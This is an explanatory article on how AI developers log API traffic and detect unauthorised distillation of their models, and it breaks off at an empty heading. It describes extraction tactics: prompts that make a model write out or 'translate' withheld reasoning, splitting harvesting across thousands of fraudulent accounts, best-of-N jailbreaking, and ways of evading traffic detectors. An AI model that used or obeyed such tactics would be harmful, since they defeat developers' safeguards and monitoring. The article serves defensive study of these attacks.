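# Retaining API interaction logs as a defence against model distillation

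## How a model is copied through its API, and what the API's logs record

Companies that sell access to AI models can keep records of the requests they receive and the answers their models give. One use of these interaction logs is to detect distillation, the training of one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is adversarial when someone, usually a competitor, does it without the permission of the teacher's developer. The competitor can collect the teacher's answers through the same interface that ordinary customers use, without breaking in to steal the model.

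Keeping such logs became a matter of dispute in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began requiring users of its strongest models to let it store their prompts and the answers for 30 days. The reasons it gave in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* were jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), espionage and extortion, but not distillation. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer an arrangement under which it stores neither prompts nor answers.

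### One request and the record it leaves

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed format in which one program asks another for a service. To use a model through an API, a customer opens an account, obtains a secret string of characters called an API key, and writes software that attaches the key to every request.

Suppose a bookshop runs a help assistant on its website, and a reader asks where her parcel is. The shop's server sends her question to the model's developer in a request. Anthropic's *API overview* shows that the shop's API key goes with the request, as does, in some cases, the identifier of a workspace, a subdivision of the shop's account. The connection also gives the developer an IP address. The request contains the name of the model, a limit on the length of the answer, the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of any tools the model may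 use, and the messages themselves. Anthropic's *Create a Message* also describes an optional field for an opaque code that stands for the individual reader, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a similar field and tells customers to hash the username or email address first, which turns it into a scrambled string that stays the same from one request to the next.

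In its standard form, the API does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the customer sends the full conversation every time, as Anthropic's *Messages examples* explain. A fifth question arrives with the first four and their answers, so a log of that one request holds the whole conversation up to that point.

The model then produces its answer, often after some intermediate reasoning, and automated classifiers may score the exchange for signs of misuse. The API sends the shop the answer, the reason the model stopped writing, counts of the input and output tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unique number for the request.

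| Stage | What the developer could record | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer opens an account | Email, billing address, payment method, date | Metadata |
| Request arrives | API key, workspace, IP address, time | Metadata |
| Developer reads the settings | Model, length limit, code for the end user | Metadata |
| Developer reads the body | System prompt, messages, files, images | Content |
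| Model runs | Reasoning and answer | Content |
| Classifiers run | Scores for kinds of misuse | Metadata derived from content |
| Response goes back | Request number, token counts, reason for stopping | Metadata |

A developer can log only the requests that reach it. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service sends requests to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

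Content means the text, code or images in the prompts and answers, and metadata means the other facts about a request. The distinction is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Your data* counts classifier results as metadata, although they summarise what a customer wrote. It also classes the template a customer uses to set the form of an answer as "system data" rather than customer content, although the template can reveal a good deal about the task.

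The distinction between content and metadata matters for catching distillation because both contain clues. CNAS sorts these clues into what the requester asks for, who the requester is, where the request comes from, and how the requester behaves over time. The first requires content, while identity and origin are metadata. Behaviour can involve both. A developer can see a surge in volume or a sudden switch to a newly released model from metadata alone, but it needs the text, or at least some fingerprint of it, to notice that two hundred accounts are sending the same template.

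### From solving equations to training a student

Researchers were copying models through paid interfaces well before chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied what they named model extraction: an adversary who can query a model, but knows neither its parameters nor its training data, tries to build a near-duplicate. Their simplest attack was school algebra. A logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, takes a list of d numbers x and returns a confidence

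p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the weights w and the constant β are the secret. Rearranged, this gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs gets d + 1 equations and can, with high probability, solve for the entire model.

The researchers tested their attacks on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied one logistic regression on Amazon exactly, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and 4,013 queries. An obvious defence is to return only the predicted class, without the confidence. This made the attacks need up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs.

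Later work extended extraction to language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) traces extraction through attacks on text classifiers to the recovery of parts of production language models. In the copying that AI companies now complain of, the copier trains a model to reproduce the original's behaviour rather than recovering its parameters.

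Take a student model that is unreliable on leap years. Its builder writes a few thousand questions of the type "Was 1900 a leap year?" and sends them to a stronger teacher, which answers that it was not, since a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if 400 divides it as well. The builder stores each question with its answer as a pair. During training the student assigns a probability to each token of the teacher's answer in turn, and an algorithm adjusts the student's parameters so as to reduce

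L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₜ the token at position t of the answer. If the student at first gives the opening "No" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the sum; once the probability has risen to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. A student that has picked up the rule, and not just the individual answers, will then also be right about 2100, a year that appeared in none of the pairs.

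A builder can train on a model's reasoning as well as its answers. If the question is whether 1900 was a leap year, the stored text then includes the steps, which are that 1900 is divisible by 4 and by 100 but not by 400, so it was not. Because these steps show the method and not just the result, many developers withhold some or all of them. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and in *Preserved thinking* it names distillation as the reason. A distiller can try to get round this by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

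The remaining form uses the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a student attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A ten-line script can score answers about leap years, but a highly capable judge is useful for harder tasks, such as checking whether a model has correctly translated an entire codebase into another programming language, as CNAS points out. The student's developer sends the teacher the student's attempts with a marking scheme, then uses the scores to train the student, which needs hardly any of the teacher's own prose. Each grading request contains the student's work, so if the teacher's developer keeps the content, it will have samples of an unfinished rival model's output.

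### When distillation breaks the rules

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic describes it as "a widely used and legitimate training method", and leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download, according to CNAS. OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3.

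Whether the same technique is a violation depends first on the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit model extraction and the use of outputs to develop models that compete with its own. Neither company bars all training on outputs. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Business terms* expressly let customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, and OpenAI's services agreement still allows for a "Permitted Exception". Under the 2023 terms, a retailer could use outputs to train a mail sorter, but a rival could not use them to train a chatbot, even if the two had sent much the same requests. The API log does not record how customers use the answers afterwards, which is where the two cases differ.

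Breaking such a clause is not in itself a crime, but CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials to do it could amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law. CNAS also reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for copying on behalf of foreign adversaries, though a domestic competitor that broke the same clause would produce the same kind of traffic.

Public accusations came nearly a decade after the first extraction research. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is far more than the 650 queries of 2016 because the task has changed. Copying a small classifier means solving for a few hundred unknowns,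 but training a student model to write code and use tools as the teacher does requires a great many examples of the teacher doing so.

### Why one harvested request looks ordinary

The volume of requests also reveals distillation, which a single request seldom does. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, which instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any consultancy might write such a prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic suspected distillation because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

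Liu and colleagues explain that this is typical because extraction methods take their queries from natural material, such as encyclopaedia text, reading-comprehension exercises and medical-knowledge questions, so each query resembles one a legitimate user would send. The attack then appears only as a weak shift in the overall mix of queries, which weakens further when the attacker's requests are mixed with those of many other users. Proxy resellers, which resell access through accounts they control, produce this kind of mixture.

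A filter that scores each request and then discards it will therefore miss many signs of distillation. The developer has to keep some record of requests for long enough to compare them with one another, though it may not need to be the full text. Volume and repetition are also weak evidence of distillation, since a firm that runs one template over fifty thousand invoices will send many similar requests too.

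### Storing a log and training on it

Retaining customers' data and training on it are separate practices under separate permissions, though customers who learn that a developer retains their data often assume it also trains on it. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs from application state. It keeps the logs, which may contain prompts and responses, to enforce its policies. Application state is data that a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, yet it still creates abuse-monitoring logs by default.

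Anthropic also separates storing data from training on it. In *API and data retention*, it promises never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. Its *Service specific terms* have one clause under which a customer may volunteer data for training, and a separate clause that lets Anthropic store and review traffic to its strongest models. Even with a promise not to train, a reviewer, a court or an intruder might one day read the stored data.

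Customers who find that too much can apply for zero data retention (ZDR). The developer then does not store their prompts and answers after processing a request, with stated exceptions such as images that OpenAI flags as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR does not cover all metadata. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its safety classifiers' results even for these customers.

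## What developers keep, for how long, and the reasons they give

OpenAI and Anthropic both normally store what customers send through their APIs for 30 days. They differ over which customers may opt out and for which models, and both keep some material for longer.

### Default periods and exceptions

OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. According to its documentation, it may keep them longer where the law requires it, or where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". A customer can apply for one of two arrangements that keep its prompts and answers out of these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets the customer use features that store data, such as saving a response to retrieve later. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also disables the saving of responses. Under either arrangement, OpenAI keeps an uploaded file until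 the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, and replace it with either Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff review only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", staff may read exchanges that classifiers mark as possible violations. OpenAI can therefore do to individual customers roughly what Anthropic did in June for a whole class of models.

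Anthropic's rules for its older models are less clear. Anthropic states in its API documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for what it calls Covered Models, which require 30-day retention. Yet it grants ZDR only on request, and its settings page labels 30-day storage "Standard data retention". When it announced the June rule, it told organisations without ZDR that nothing would change for them, which makes sense only if it was already storing their content. Anthropic therefore probably keeps logs from ordinary API accounts for 30 days, whichever Claude model they use.

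The longest retention period in Anthropic's rules applies to flagged material. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR or an arrangement for handling health records under the US privacy law HIPAA. For a ZDR customer, the systems presumably have to flag the request while Anthropic is still processing it. A classifier can flag a request for help building a weapon at that stage, but it is much less likely to flag distillation, because each request looks ordinary.

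Both companies also make an exception for legal obligations, and in 2025 a court order overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day limit for some months. The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a lawsuit had asked the court to make OpenAI keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI told its users at the time that the order affected most ChatGPT subscribers and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve. The obligation ended on 9 October 2025, with some exceptions, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

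When a customer buys Claude from a cloud company, the rules depend on who acts as the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor on its own API, in Microsoft Foundry, on Claude Platform on AWS, and in one of the two versions of Claude that Google Cloud sells. Google is the processor for the other version, which it manages, and Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock. Customers of these last two services must still enable retention before using a Covered Model, but the records stay with the cloud company.

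| Service | Period for content | Who can opt out | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Customers with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
| Claude API, older models | Probably 30 days | Customers with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic |
| Claude API, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Customers with special authorisation | Anthropic |
| Covered Models on Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days | Customers eligible for a special programme | Amazon |
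| Covered Models on Google Cloud, Google-managed | 30 days | Customers eligible for a special programme | Google |

Under the special programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer keeps the monitored records in its own cloud storage. Until EFS is fully available, Anthropic lets some eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal applications.

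### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a Covered Model as one whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create "elevated risk if misused". Anthropic decides which models qualify and adds them to a public list. It added Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the 5.1 versions of both on 31 August, and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Fable and Mythos versions with the same number share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Anyone can buy access to Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners.

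The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR. Suppose a bank with ZDR on all its accounts wants to try Fable 5. Its first request fails with error 400, the general code for a request the API cannot accept, and a message that the "organization or workspace must have data retention enabled". The bank's default workspace always follows the setting for the whole organisation, so the bank needs a second one. An administrator selects the second workspace on the data retention page in Anthropic's console, switches it to 30-day retention and accepts the terms that appear. Requests to Fable 5 from that workspace now succeed, and the bank's other workspaces keep ZDR.

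The bank has good reason to keep its older applications out of the new workspace. Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a Covered Model, so requests to older models from there would apparently lose ZDR too. In Microsoft Foundry, a customer with ZDR has to create a separate Azure subscription rather than just a separate workspace.

After Anthropic stores the bank's prompts and answers, automated systems search them for signs of harm. Anthropic promises, on the help page about its current practices, that by default none of its personnel can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled route, and the system logs each access in a record they cannot suppress or alter. Eligible customers can also add encryption keys that they manage themselves and receive a record of who has looked at their data.

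Anthropic has loosened the wording of these promises since June, though it may not have changed what its reviewers do. The original text, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, said employees could see a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. It also said reviewers used tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading what they read. The current page gives a flag for "potential harm" only as an example of when a review may happen, and omits the sentence about the tools.

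The last step is deletion, which happens automatically after 30 days unless the law requires Anthropic to keep the data or its systems have flagged it. The Fable 5 launch post promised deletion "in almost all cases". A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* took "almost" to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wished. He was right that 30 days is a minimum, but he overstated Anthropic's freedom to keep data, since flagged sessions have a two-year limit.

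### How Amazon Bedrock enforces the rule

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applies the rule through a setting that it calls the data retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* ranks four modes from the least to the most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

In "none" mode, AWS stores nothing. In "default" mode, it follows the policy of the model the customer is using. With "aws_review", the customer also allows AWS staff to read its prompts and answers, and with "provider_data_share" it allows AWS to pass them to the model's developer. Each model has a list of accepted modes. If the customer's mode ranks below the lowest on that list, AWS marks the model as unavailable and rejects requests to it.

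A customer can set the mode for a whole account in one region or for a single project, and the project's setting takes priority. If the bank sets its account to "none" and one project to "aws_review", only that project can use Fable 5. The same project can still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, without AWS storing anything, because Opus 4.8 accepts "none". Retention on Bedrock therefore depends on the model, whereas on Anthropic's own platform it depends on the workspace. The bank's administrators can also block every mode except "none" across the organisation, which rules out Covered Models unless the bank has an exemption.

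AWS and Anthropic at first gave conflicting accounts of where the records went. In June, Fable 5 accepted only "provider_data_share". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that this was a sharp break, because data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. An early version of AWS's documentation told customers that AWS would share their prompts with Anthropic. AWS's launch announcement, quoted by TomAnthony on Hacker News in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, warned that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic's help page told the same customers that their retained data would stay in their AWS environment.

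AWS's current rules match Anthropic's version. AWS keeps the content of requests to Fable models for up to 30 days, its own staff do any review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. The old sharing mode still exists, but AWS describes it as a legacy setting that currently shares nothing. AWS seems to have made the change before Fable 5.2 came out in November, because the edition of the page for its European cloud includes the new mode and lists Fable 5.1 but not 5.2.

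This settled a question of confidentiality but made detection somewhat harder. If one organisation splits its requests between Anthropic's API and Bedrock, Anthropic has the text of one part and AWS has the text of the other. Neither can compare the two parts unless they have also arranged to share what they find.

### The argument for looking across requests

Anthropic's central argument for the rule is that some misuse shows only when an analyst or a classifier can compare many requests. Its first example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose that each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

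1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts would then fail against this attacker about three times in four. A system that stores earlier requests could detect the near-identical prompts after a dozen attempts and block the account. Anthropic's other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the attacker splits the work into steps that may each look harmless.

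Its 186-page risk report of August 2026 adds two more. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the development of biological weapons, which would take a long series of requests, and the theft of a customer's account or API key, which lets an intruder use the customer's own access to Claude to attack that customer's systems, data or staff. Anthropic reports that it has seen attacks of the second kind and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. This is the most concrete evidence it offers, and in these cases storing a customer's data helps protect that same customer. As rud.is observes, security teams have long kept records of network activity for much the same reason.

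OpenAI accepts that misuse can show up as a pattern across conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported her remarks in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for such patterns without showing its staff the text. In *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI says that its customers handle financial records, health data and confidential plans, and gives this as a reason to leave that information under their control.

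The two companies therefore agree that a safeguard needs some record of earlier requests, but disagree about who should keep it. The examples support keeping some record much better than they support any particular storage rule. A few hundred near-identical prompts might arrive within an hour, so a record kept briefly would be enough to catch them, but a patient attacker could spread the work over three months, well beyond a 30-day window. Anthropic's help page gives no reason for choosing 30 days over seven or ninety.

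Anthropic said in its risk report that the decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and acknowledged "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but judged retention essential for stopping attacks that span several requests. OpenAI previewed its alternative the following week. Anthropic later agreed to let enterprise customers keep the records on their own cloud infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Anthropic probably believes its own argument, since it accepted a commercial risk, but that is not evidence that 30-day logs catch these attacks.

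### Whether distillation is one of the reasons

Anthropic may also have wanted the logs to catch distillation. The argument about many requests applies to distillation at least as well as to espionage, and Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese developers of distillation four months before the rule took effect.

Anthropic has not given defence against distillation as a reason in its main explanations of the rule. The June help page, the current help page and the page that defines Covered Models do not mention distillation. The launch announcement from AWS mentions only patterns of misuse that are not visible from a single exchange. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic promised not to use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose". It later denied, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it had adopted the policy because it wanted to train on enterprise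 data. Anthropic also puts its ban on training competing models and its clause on storing traffic in separate contract documents.

Anthropic's August risk report, which the blogger thezvi summarised section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses distillation and retention separately. It covers distillation among the ways Anthropic may be speeding up AI development elsewhere, and later lists the retention policy among the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train another model, by someone who gets round controls such as regional restrictions. The defences it describes alter what the model shows. One replaces Claude's reasoning with a summary, and another paraphrases the text Claude writes between tool calls.

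Anthropic connects data retention and distillation most closely in an appendix on the theft of model weights, the parameters that make up a model. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more rewarding as stricter checks on customers, limits on ZDR, and defences against distillation make it harder to get an unguarded model in other ways. Anthropic lists limits on ZDR separately from defences against distillation, but sees both as ways of making its models' abilities harder to obtain without safeguards.

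None of this prevents Anthropic from searching the logs for distillation. It has promised to use them only for safety, and it regards distillation as a safety problem. In a February post, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's protections against uses such as developing bioweapons. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and fraud. A company can also easily use logs it stored for one purpose for another. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for about two weeks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk from biological misuse to be low. thezvi agreed, but wrote that his main worry was that the contractors had used the access for distillation. The content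 of the same logs could help to show whether they had.

Still, the rule would be an odd choice if distillation were its main target. It affected only organisations with ZDR, which requires Anthropic's approval. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese developers in February are unlikely to have had that approval, so their requests would already have been in its ordinary logs. The June rule also does not cover the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models used in all but one of the distillation operations in the September report, which spans December 2025 to August 2026. The exception involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The rule could help against a distiller who works through an approved customer, such as a company that resells Claude inside its own product and has ZDR for all its traffic.

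## How distillation is detected in API traffic

A developer can look for distillation in a single request, in one account's requests over time, or across many accounts. Developers publish few measurements of their own detectors, so most known error rates come from researchers who tested on public data.

### One request

A single request can reveal distillation if it asks for protected reasoning, the internal working that the developer withholds from users. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a distiller that told Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages. Another added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A classifier can learn to recognise such wording. It scores the prompt, and often the answer too, and the system blocks the request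 if the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic announced stronger defences of this kind in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Its classifier works in two stages and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic had already built a two-stage system against jailbreaks, described in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. In that system, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can have many false positives because its flags lead only to another check. If it passes on 5% of ordinary requests, and the second stage wrongly blocks 2% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests and runs the slower classifier on only one in twenty.

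OpenAI also uses classifiers to scan the instructions its models write for outside tools before the customer receives them, because a distiller can tell a model to copy its reasoning into those instructions (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

These checks run while the developer processes the request, so they need no stored log. They miss distillation that doesn't ask for reasoning. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published would probably pass, as would many requests to grade an answer. Attackers can also probe the filter. One lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

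### One account over a period

Even a very accurate classifier makes too many mistakes for a developer to ban an account on a single flag. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, independently of one another. An honest customer who sends 667 requests then has a

1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁷ ≈ 0.49

chance of at least one flag. If the developer waits for five flags, the chance falls to about 0.06%. This takes a running count for each account, but not the text of the requests. Anthropic could keep such a count even for customers with ZDR, since it stores their classifier results. It already sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, 许 reports. In practice the errors are not independent, because a customer whose ordinary work resembles extraction will collect flags day after day.

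Researchers have also tried to judge an account by how its requests relate to one another. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measures how far each query lies from its nearest neighbour among the account's other queries. For ordinary users these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they deviate too far from it. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected every attack without a false alarm. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', which is no better than chance. SEAT, a 2021 detector that counts pairs of very similar queries, had a false-positive rate below 0.05% on images. On text the rate was 14.3%, and SEAT caught only 15.0% of attackers.

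Counting requests per account is not enough to detect distillation, because an attacker can lower the count by opening more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. Spread over 30 days, that would be 22 a day, which a bookshop's help assistant could easily exceed. The average also varies widely between campaigns. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or up to about 850 each. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. A limit of 200 requests per account per day would stop most of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign and many honest businesses, but probably none of Moonshot's accounts.

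Reading the content helps less than one might expect, because evidence accumulates slowly within each account. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, models a monitor whose evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries v:

z ≈ ε√v,

where z is the number of standard deviations from normal and ε is the strength of the signal in one query. Take an invented ε of 0.05 and an alarm at z = 3. An account can then send 3,600 queries before the alarm goes off. At 667 queries z is only about 1.3, a level that roughly one honest account in ten would exceed by chance. But if the developer knew that 24 such accounts belonged together, it could pool their 16,000 queries and z would rise to 6.3. Detectors that look at many accounts together try to recover this lost evidence.

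### A test for whole windows of traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 tests whether the overall mix of queries in a window of 1,500 differs from ordinary traffic. The queries may come from one account or many, and the detector does not identify which requests or accounts are part of a distillation attempt.

The detector first uses a small language model to turn each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Queries about similar things get vectors that lie close together. It then compares the window with an equally large sample of past traffic that the developer believes to be honest. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With x₁ … xₘ for the vectors of the past sample and y₁ … yₙ for those of the new window, it is

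MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The function k measures how similar two vectors are. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within the past sample to the average similarity within the new window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between vectors in one and vectors in the other.

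Suppose pairs of ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.40. The result for an ordinary window is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.40 = 0. A window full of leap-year questions might have an internal similarity of 0.70 but a similarity of only 0.30 to past traffic, which gives 0.40 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.50. This window is clearly unusual, even though each question in it could be innocent.

The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of honest samples and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The detector flagged far fewer than the expected 5% of honest windows because it averages a new window's score over 20 past samples, which removes much of the random variation. With a single past sample, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

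They tested the detector on fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal queries. The attacks came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news items, yes-or-no questions and medical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The researchers also mixed attack queries into normal windows, as happens when an attacker uses many accounts or adds innocent requests as cover. They adapted six older methods to the same test, of which two appear here with the new detector:

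| Method | Honest windows flagged | Caught at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic, was better at finding very diluted attacks, but it flagged one in seven windows of legitimate traffic.

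In a test on five of the pairings, with 5% attack queries, the detector caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. A developer therefore has to accumulate queries, or at least their vectors, before the detector is of much use.

An attacker who knew about the detector could partly evade it. In one test, the researchers chose attack queries that resembled normal traffic, and detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Contaminated reference data weakened the detector more. When attack queries made up 5% of the past traffic assumed to be honest, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and caught only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attack queries. A developer that has unknowingly served a distiller for months could have this problem.

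The low false-positive rate is probably due partly to the choice of data. In most pairings the normal traffic came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews, and film reviews are fairly easy to tell apart from Wikipedia sentences. A real API handles thousands of tasks, and the mixture changes every week.

### Groups of accounts in real chat logs

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested several detectors on the WildChat logs and found distillation much harder to detect among real users. Khilar treated each scrambled IP address as an account and replaced 50 of the accounts in a given week with simulated distillers. Each distiller sent about 33 queries a week, or about 1,640 in total, so no account stood out by volume. Detectors that judged accounts individually caught at most 1% of the campaigns. A version of the June detector caught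 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems, but its false alarm rate was 11.6%, although Khilar had set it to 1%.

Groups of honest users also send similar requests. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A distillation campaign stands out only if its traffic is more distinctive than that of the most distinctive honest group in the same week.

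Khilar's best detector summarises the topics of each account's queries and measures how they deviate from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction, regardless of how far, because a distiller can hide by adding ordinary questions. An account that sends half mathematics problems and half everyday questions is closer to the average user than one that sends only mathematics, but it still deviates in the direction of mathematics. The detector raises an alarm if the most closely aligned group of accounts scores above roughly the 99th percentile of the groups it found in past weeks.

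Khilar finalised the detector's design before testing it on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to build it. It caught every campaign that used only mathematics problems, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When half of each account's queries were ordinary ones, it caught between 50% and 96%, depending on the setting. It caught at most 4% of campaigns that sent real users' prompts with useful topics over-represented. Those campaigns also helped the attacker less, raising a small student model's score on a mathematics test by 2.2 percentage points instead of 10.4.

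These results do not yet carry over to a large API. The simulated distillers made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or less, and 50 distillers among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. Splitting the accounts into smaller groups doesn't solve this. A developer with a million accounts could test them in 4,000 groups of 250, but a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 80 false alarms a week. If 1,000 distillers were spread evenly across the groups, most groups would contain none.

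An attacker can also evade detection by starting slowly. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks that the detector used to set its threshold, detection fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed copy of older reference data alongside the current data, which would require a developer to keep some data for longer than the usual 30 days.

### Finding accounts that share software

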